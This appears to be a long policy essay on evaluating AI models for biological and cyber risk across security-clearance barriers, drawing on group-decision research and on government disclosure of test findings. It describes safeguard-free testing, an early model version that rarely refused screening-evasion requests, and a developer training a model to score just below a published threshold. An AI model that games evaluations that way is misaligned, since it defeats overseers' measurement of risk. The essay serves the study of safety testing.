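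Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only seven (18%) of the 38 divided groups that reached a decision. Discussion even made things worse in the first divided version, where individual support for B rose from 61% beforehand to 75% afterwards. All seven divided groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred it before the discussion.

One weakness of the experiment is that the "best" candidate was simply the one with the most good points, and a third of the fully informed students initially preferred someone else. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed much of this ambiguity in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a score and paying people to find the best candidate. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

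Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports its two main correlations. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of the privately held facts that the group brought out, but only 0.25 with the share of its discussion spent on those facts. The first measure therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality, and the second for about 6%. So bringing out every private fact seems to matter more than discussing such facts at length.

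Lu and colleagues also found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions. The size of the effect depends on whether "eight times less likely" compares success rates or odds. If 80% of fully informed groups succeed, dividing the success rate by eight gives 10%, while dividing the odds by eight gives about 33%. Either drop would be serious for a team deciding whether a model is dangerous.

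### When the law stops people sharing

The students in these experiments were allowed to tell each other everything but mostly failed to. In a divided team, the analyst may want to explain why stage four matters but be forbidden to, and better meetings can't remove that restriction.

Sanitized summaries may cause another problem, because they often give uncleared people the cleared side's conclusion without the facts behind it. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the other members' preferences, compared with 28% of those who did. When groups met in person, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they began with preferences. A conclusion from the analyst is such a preference, and the others are less able to contradict the analyst than anyone else on the team.

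Early verdicts are hard to undo, which is a reason for the virologist not to reach her own before she hears the analyst's. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information and then a record of a discussion that contained all the facts. Hardly any of them found the best answer, even though nobody was there to pressure them. It would be safer for both sides to write down their observations stage by stage, and to put off any overall verdict until they have exchanged as many of these as the law allows.

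A security barrier is also less harmful than the experiments suggest because it works in one direction. The virologist and the engineer can tell the analyst everything they know, so if she makes the final judgement, she can have all the facts. The danger is greater when someone on the open side makes the decision, such as the head of an AI company. But even the analyst has to know what to ask for, and a pointed question about stage four would reveal why she was asking. She could also have every fact and still judge wrongly. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even after sharing all their information, because people favour evidence that fits what they already think.

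A formal barrier also makes it obvious who knows what. The students knew only that others might have different information. In later experiments, groups shared more and decided better when they knew which member knew what. Everyone on the fictional team knows that the analyst has read the classified files, so they at least know who has the missing facts.

Researchers design hidden profiles so that the private facts outweigh the shared ones, so the eightfold figure describes cases built to mislead. Stasser and Titus point out that if the private facts point the same way as the shared ones, a group can choose correctly by following its members' first impressions. If the classified files merely confirm what virologists already believe about the hard stages, the barrier reduces the team's accuracy very little. An uncleared person can't tell which situation they are in, which is a good reason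 for the cleared side to tell them whenever the law permits.

Familiarity among team members may also help. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a case to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect when every member had the same evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had clues the others lacked. A team that works across the barrier for several years may therefore judge risk better than one whose cleared member changes every year.

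### The case for keeping everything closed

A fully cleared team can discuss all the evidence, and its evidence may also be better. A virologist can usually identify the stages that are hard in a well-equipped laboratory. Quite different problems may stop a small group with poor equipment, little money and a need to hide, and some of the best records of such attempts are secret. Anthropic has acknowledged that restricted information weakened its assessment of state biological programmes, which suggests that companies are affected by the lack of such evidence.

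But secret records can also mislead analysts. They describe people who worked without AI, so a step that stopped a group twenty years ago may be the one that a model now makes easy. Analysts with access to secrets can also share a mistake. In the classified estimate on Iraq, they judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons, but the inspectors who searched it after the invasion found no stockpiles.

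Secrecy more clearly benefits the test itself. Tasks on a closed network are unlikely to end up in a model's training data, and they never appear in the developer's logs. Cleared staff can therefore reuse the tasks on models released years apart and compare the scores, which is risky with a public test.

Unclassified tests can have this advantage too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test built from 21 unpublished experimental results supplied by seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, and the academics needed no clearance to provide them. However, 21 results are too few for a precise score, and the test stops being private as soon as the academics publish.

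In cybersecurity, testers can build new targets. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the institute deliberately planted no route for an attacker. Both models still found a way in, although there was no prepared solution that could leak.

The remaining argument for a closed team is that its members can speak more candidly. Cleared colleagues can write "this answer would work" in a shared log, while an analyst writing for uncleared readers has to choose every word carefully and may be so vague that nobody acts. A junior member may also find it easier to call a model dangerous if the remark can't reach the press or the developer.

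Still, people who are free to disagree don't always do so. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a partner more highly when the partner mentioned facts that supported their own preference. In another, groups with a habit of criticism outperformed groups that valued consensus. A small closed team of old colleagues could easily mistake agreement for competence. The team's leader could ask one member to argue against each finding, but Nicholson and colleagues report that this method increased personal friction even as it improved decisions.

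### False alarms

Overall accuracy can hide whether a team's errors are false alarms or missed dangers. A false alarm may delay a useful model or lead its developer to block harmless requests, while a missed danger may give an attacker access to a dangerous model.

Experts can raise a false alarm by crediting a model with information that anyone could already find. OpenAI's tests of o1 show how subtle the difference can be between speeding up a search and providing new information. All six biologists who used o1 for a week found it significantly more useful than the internet alone for answering questions about biological threats. All six mentioned faster searching, but only two said that o1 had been significantly helpful in providing information they wouldn't have found online. A different group of experts judged that the model could summarise published work on new chemical and biological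 threats, but that it gave no significant help in designing them beyond existing resources.

In the nuclear tests, the experts at first rated four of the 42 conversations High. OpenAI sent these to other experts, who lowered all four to Medium or Low. OpenAI doesn't explain why the first ratings were too high, but one plausible reason is that the first experts overrated public information.

Clearance could make experts either less or more likely to overestimate risk. An uncleared expert who doesn't know which stage matters may worry about a model's fluent answer on a stage that has never been an obstacle. A cleared expert may be alarmed to see something from a secret file in a model's answer, without knowing that it is also in a textbook. The best protection is probably to compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine, as Amazon did, because this shows what the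 model adds regardless of what the experts assume is public.

### Missed dangers

Testers miss a danger when they draw out too little of what a model can do. OpenAI tested several models on laboratory tasks, using different software to connect them to the internet. With a browsing tool made by the company Ranger, o1-mini ordered DNA from a supplier successfully 100% of the time, but it never succeeded without the tool. On another task, finding a published virus genome in a public database, o1-preview scored 100% without Ranger's tool and zero with it. The older GPT-4 Turbo also scored 100% on the DNA order with Ranger's tool, while o1 scored zero. A team that had tried only one setup could have reached the wrong conclusion about either task.

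The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that o1 scored so unreasonably low on many of the tests that he wouldn't take the results seriously as assessments. He also thought OpenAI might have tested a different version from the one it released.

More recent tests remove safeguards, which are one cause of low scores. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, covers several versions of that model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found that an early version without the external filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and SecureBio finished its report on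 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio could work this quickly because it was free to tell OpenAI what had gone wrong. A cleared tester might have had to write a summary and wait for someone to approve it.

Review procedures can also correct one kind of error but miss the other. OpenAI asked for a second opinion only on nuclear conversations that the first expert had rated High or above. This can correct false alarms but can't catch a danger that the first expert rated below High. Suppose six of 42 conversations deserve a High rating, and the first expert recognises four of them, misses two, and wrongly rates four others High. If the second experts make no mistakes, they confirm the four real dangers and clear the four false alarms, but they never see the two that the first expert missed, so a third of the dangers are missing from the final record.

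The team could also send some of the other 34 conversations for review. Ten chosen at random would have only about a 51% chance of including at least one of the two missed dangers. Rereading everything the first expert rated Medium would probably work better, because an expert who underrates a High conversation is more likely to call it Medium than Low.

### Which design leads to which error?

The table shows how each design could produce the two errors. It is an inference from how the designs work, since nobody appears to have measured their error rates.

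| Design | How it could cause a false alarm | How it could cause a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reading room | A visitor assumes that whatever is secret must be important | A visitor who may only read can't try better prompts |
| Sanitized summary | Uncleared experts don't know which stages matter, so they worry about all of them | A reassuring verdict hides weak elicitation |
| Split pipeline | Cleared graders don't know what is already public | Prompts that suit the proxy tasks draw out too little on the real ones |
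| Rotating cleared reviewer | A reviewer who is new to the secrets is too impressed by them | The reviewer's knowledge of elicitation ages during the term |

The split pipeline is probably the most likely to miss a danger, because the people who are best at elicitation can't read the model's failures. A sanitized summary can lead to a missed danger or a false alarm, depending on what the analyst removes. If the analyst leaves out that stage four is the hard one, the virologist may raise an alarm about a model that helps only with stages one to three, or dismiss one that helps only with stage four.

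A reading room can also lead to unnoticed errors. Lightle and colleagues traced many of their groups' failures to people who misremembered facts that only they had been given, so nobody else could correct them. A visitor who has to leave her notes behind can make the same mistake. If she remembers stage three instead of stage four, her uncleared colleagues have no way to notice.

### Measuring the difference

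Researchers could test this by giving the same model and tasks to fully cleared teams and to divided teams, then comparing their judgements with an agreed answer. According to CAISI, the American and British institutes have tested one model, o1, using automatically graded questions, tasks for agents and expert probing. But they worked together, so their results can't show what two separate teams would have concluded.

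The hardest part of testing this is finding an agreed answer that doesn't rest on experts' projections. A harmless laboratory task could provide one. Organisers could first run a trial in which beginners try to grow a safe microbe, half with a model's help and half with only a search engine. The difference between the two groups' success rates would be the answer. The teams would then receive the model, its transcripts and the tasks, and predict whether the model had raised the success rate by more than a set amount.

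The first version of the experiment would need no real secrets. The organisers could write a file about where earlier beginners had failed and declare it controlled. Everyone in the "cleared" teams could read it. In each divided team only one member could, and that person could summarise it for the others only as a real agency's rules would allow. The organisers would assign people to teams at random. Real cleared teams probably have fewer people who are good at elicitation, so comparing existing teams would mix the effect of restricted access with differences in skill.

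The model should have made a real difference in half of the cases, so that the organisers can count false alarms and missed dangers separately. The controlled file should contradict the open evidence in half of the cases of each kind and agree with it in the other half. If divided teams do worse only when the two conflict, how much the barrier reduces accuracy overall depends on how often real controlled information contradicts what uncleared experts believe. Cleared staff could use past assessments to estimate how often that happens.

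Every team should also get the same instructions about whether a correct answer exists. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer private facts when they think they are solving a problem than when they think they are making a judgement. The organisers should record which facts each team mentioned, because Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the discussion of unshared facts affected decision quality. A divided team might fail because the rules withheld a fact, or because nobody mentioned a fact that the rules allowed.

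To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60%, the organisers would need about 80 independent judgements from each kind of team. Ten teams could provide these by judging eight cases each, but judgements from the same team tend to be similar, so 20 teams of each kind would be safer. With three people in a team, that makes 120 participants. It is feasible to recruit that many uncleared scientists and engineers, but much harder to recruit that many with clearances. An agency could instead repeat the study with a few real cleared teams and classified tasks, and check whether their errors follow the same pattern as the uncleared teams' errors. It could use a network like Zero Energy, because a successful break-in proves that a model is capable of one, although a failure may only reflect poor prompts.

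## Who learns what the cleared side finds?

A finding can't protect anyone until it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose the fictional team's analyst concludes that a new model gives amateurs real help with stage four, the stage that used to stop them. The developer could block that help. Rival developers could check whether their own models give the same help, allied governments could watch for people using it, and outside researchers could look for mistakes in the test. Each needs a different amount of detail, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

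### The developer and its rivals

In Britain, developers can hear about a problem quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from 2026. The team shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the companies "actually strengthen their system with us."

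American developers are less certain what they will be told. Under the June 2026 executive order, they are to receive cyber assessments only "as appropriate", which Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, takes in a letter to mean that NSA's director decides (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On nuclear risk, NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.

Rival developers could also use a finding, because a weakness in one model is often present in others. When Anthropic investigated the flaw behind the June export controls, it found that models from two other companies could do the same things. If a government tells only the first developer about stage four, an attacker can switch to a rival's model. But telling rivals reveals something about the first developer's unreleased product, and developers that hand over models voluntarily may stop if this happens often. The analyst could avoid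 this by sending every developer the same warning about stage four without naming the model that prompted it.

It isn't clear whether the US government does anything like this. It has set up a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, which might pass findings between companies, but the terms on which AI companies take part are not public.

Official advice favours openness about incidents in which AI agents, during training or testing, take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for such incidents, ending with coordinating with the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. NSA therefore supports public reporting of what goes wrong during a test, even though the test's results may stay secret.

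### Britain and the Mythos models

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was too good at cyberattacks for the company to release broadly. The Star reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

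That result was useful to network defenders and didn't show attackers how to get through a network. It was also imprecise, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Readers learned that the model could complete the attack, but not how reliably. More attempts would have narrowed the range without revealing anything else about the test.

The institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. An outside reader sees the three successes in ten but can't know which other findings the institute shared only privately.

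Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute therefore apparently had nothing to publish that month. The FT called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and reported that comparable American organisations did get access.

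Anthropic gave no public reason, and none of the published accounts cites security rules as the cause. The institute has cleared staff and had tested earlier Mythos models, and the June export controls had ended two months before. Others guessed at the motive. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought the US government increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset, and therefore distrusts foreign institutes that rely on early access to American models.

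Withholding one model also doesn't establish a policy of withholding models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but had no access to 5.1.

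Whatever the reason, the British government lost the chance to examine the model first-hand before its launch. It could still ask Washington what the American testers had found, but, like an uncleared colleague given a summary, it couldn't check the answer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more capacity than CAISI, the American tester.

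Countries can share evaluation methods more easily than findings. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the British and American institutes, completed and published its first guidance on good practice (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's meeting). A Kenyan or Korean tester can learn from the guidance how to run an evaluation, but would learn much more from the findings of the American evaluations.

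### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the new executive order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI could keep testing models and working with other agencies.

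On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported NSA's involvement and the protection of critical infrastructure, but objected that outside researchers and benchmark developers build on published findings and businesses use them. For example, CAISI had published security weaknesses in the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American companies avoid them. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow it to withhold the details of a dangerous test.

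By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. Critics told the AP that the White House, to which CAISI's staff now informally report, might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. ABC News notes that others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

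"Stopped publishing" is too strong, though. CAISI lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the reported halt. On 23 July it and the British institute issued a joint assessment of another Chinese model (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). In November it put out a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

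So CAISI has published methods and assessments of Chinese models since June, but apparently no assessment of a new American one. In the Kimi K3 report, for example, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models are unnamed, so a reader learns that they are far better at cyberattacks than Kimi K3, but not which is the most dangerous or whether one is much more dangerous than the rest.

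How much the public lost in June is hard to measure. In 2024 CAISI published joint results with Britain on American models, including OpenAI's o1. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the two published ones that Budd cites both concern DeepSeek. It may already have been moving towards publishing mainly about Chinese models before anyone told it to stop publishing.

The pattern matters because outsiders can't easily reproduce the findings that CAISI is still withholding. Any university with enough computers can download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and repeat the test behind CAISI's published findings. But only a small group of testers gets American models with their safeguards switched off, so nobody else can repeat those tests.

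### Asking for the framework in court

The White House withheld even the metrics for the new cyber tests, along with the rest of its August framework, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued Cairncross's office, the science adviser's office and the Commerce and Treasury departments, and sought a preliminary injunction. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's objections. The group supports rigorous testing but argues that the executive branch is deciding which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight. It also fears that officials could use the process to reward friendly companies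 and punish others. The complaint, as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, calls the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

The first records arrived within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly all of the 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

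The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal basis for these arrangements. On 30 October the government still declined to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

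Of the 30 records on the list of those withheld, 28 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have a model before its release, according to Bot Mutiny. The messages take up 46 of the 60 pages, a draft of an executive order takes up seven, and the framework itself takes up the other seven. No record contains GOLD EAGLE's terms.

Most of the withheld pages, then, are about customers and access. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had supplied. An attacker would like to know which organisations hold an unreleased model, and confidentiality is also a reasonable ground for hiding the names, but it is a poor one for hiding the framework. Officials relied on other exemptions for the framework. They warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but the public can't judge that claim without reading the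 seven pages, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on it.

The secrecy also makes uncleared testers' work harder. A cybersecurity expert without clearance, for example, can't write useful proxy tasks for a test if she doesn't know what it measures.

### Why a government might withhold a finding

The Wall Street Journal reported that the June instruction reflected a growing worry that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Publishing a finding can make that misuse easier. If the analyst announced that a particular model helps with stage four, anyone who had failed at that stage would know which model to try. They would also learn that stage four is the one that matters, which may have been the most closely guarded fact in the classified study.

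Publishing test items or exact thresholds could also let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies give the government access voluntarily, and one that expects the press to report its model's weaknesses might hand over its next model later or attach more conditions.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car crash tests, whose results the US government publishes. The comparison is fair as far as accountability goes, but knowing which model can break into a network helps people break into networks, whereas crash test results don't help anyone cause a crash.

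These arguments are strong for a new finding about an available model and weaker for most other things. Software researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it once a fix is out, or after a set period such as 90 days. An agency could do the same with a closed model, because the developer can change it for every user at once. This wouldn't work with an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the old version keep it. CAISI has recently done nearly the reverse, publishing on the open-weight GLM-5.2 while saying nothing about closed American models. This is probably because GLM-5.2 didn't score high enough to worry anyone.

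A government can also publish a score and its margin of error without the tasks. Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs Axiomatic AI, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). He argues that AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and that closing the gap requires public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. I think he is right about methods, but a public benchmark for the tasks nearest to a real weapon would reveal the answers, so some of it has to stay closed.

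### What secret patents did to later research

The best measurements of the harm secrecy does come from patents rather than AI. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied the US Patent Office's secrecy programme during the Second World War. The office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. Each order stopped the examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The orders were most common in technology that mattered to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

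This makes a useful natural experiment, because some inventions were kept secret for a few years and others from the same period weren't. Gross compared them and found that secrecy reduced and delayed follow-on invention and made it harder to bring products to market. Companies also moved their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders. The programme does seem to have achieved its aim of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

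A simple comparison could understate the loss, because officials didn't choose applications at random, and the important inventions they picked would probably have attracted more follow-on work than average. It could also overstate the loss, because patents don't record what cleared engineers built in secret from the same ideas, so some work that appears lost may have been done out of public view.

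A later study had similar results. In *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri matched inventions kept secret by orders under a 1951 law with similar open ones. The secret inventions led to far fewer later inventions, and the gap remained after the orders ended.

In AI, this applies quite well to tools and methods. If the engineer discovers that reading ten failed transcripts exposes most scoring faults, other testers can build on that, and hiding it would hold them back as hiding a circuit design held back radio engineers. A harness, an elicitation technique or a way of calculating error margins is an invention in the same sense as a patented one, and is mostly harmless.

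It applies badly to the finding about stage four. Gross could treat each missing follow-on invention as a loss, at least once the war was over. When a risk finding spreads, the follow-on work includes both better safeguards and better attacks, and secrecy is meant to prevent the attacks. Counting later publications doesn't separate the two. Someone would have to trace how many developers fixed the problem and how many attackers tried to exploit it, and nobody seems to have done so.

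Delayed release would also be less useful for AI than it was for wartime research. A wartime secrecy order lasted a few years, and a radar circuit from 1942 was still worth studying in 1946. AI companies replace their best models within months, so an assessment released after three years would describe an obsolete model. Only the method and the threat model would still be useful, and the threat model is the part most likely to stay dangerous, so the agency would have good reason to keep withholding it.

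### Never hearing, and never telling

The engineer in a split pipeline hands over his harness and may hear nothing more. Even if the analyst thanks him, he doesn't know whether the scores were right, whether she had to patch his code or whether anyone used the result. He may repeat mistakes in the next harness because nobody told him about them.

No first-hand account by an uncleared builder of AI tests appears to be public. An extreme case from outside AI is the wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge, where young women, many just out of high school, watched dials and turned knobs on calutrons, machines that separated uranium isotopes. Managers didn't tell them what the machines did. One operator, Gladys Owens, reportedly understood what she had worked on only about fifty years later, when she toured the plant and saw a photograph of herself at the controls.

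The operators nevertheless beat the physicists in a production race, as the physicists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. Feynman's punch-card operators at Los Alamos, by contrast, worked faster once they knew the purpose of their calculations. The difference probably lies in the task, since inventing a better way to calculate requires understanding and holding a dial steady mainly requires attention. Writing a test harness is much more like inventing a better way to calculate.

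In Davies's account of Britain's red team, his team finds a weakness, the company tries to repair it, and the team hears back. The uncleared engineer lacks this kind of feedback. An agency could give him a little of it without revealing any task. After each assessment, it could tell him how many runs finished, how many faults the cleared staff found in his code, and whether they relied on the scores.

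Cleared people have the opposite problem, since they know what happened and can't tell anyone. Tommy Flowers, the Post Office engineer who built the Colossus codebreaking machines during the Second World War, later wrote that he was disappointed to learn they would stay secret indefinitely. He had to listen to praise for ENIAC, a later American computer, without mentioning his own. When he applied for a loan to build a similar machine, he couldn't tell the bank that he had already built several, and it reportedly turned him down because it didn't believe such a machine could work.

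Some scientists accept that they can't publish secret work. James Ellis, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, worked out around 1970 that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Three researchers in the United States published essentially the same method a few years later and became famous for it. In his 1987 history of the work, Ellis didn't sound bitter. He observed that most scientists want to publish first, but that cryptography is most valuable when opponents know as little as possible about it. GCHQ released the history in December 1997, a few weeks after he died.

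Both men had permanent jobs in government. A virologist on an eighteen-month term will return to a university that judges her by her publications, and she can lose a grant or a promotion over a gap that long. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute already make a financial sacrifice. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". Publishing during the tour gives them something to show the next employer, but those who spend it on closed work may leave with only a job title and be unable to discuss the work.

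An agency could soften this by deciding at the start which parts of the work the reviewer may publish, most obviously statistical methods, grading procedures and tests on harmless proxy tasks. It could also write her an unclassified reference that states how many assessments she reviewed and whether her objections changed any of them. The reference would help her career, and the agency would have to keep a record of the effect of her objections in order to write it.
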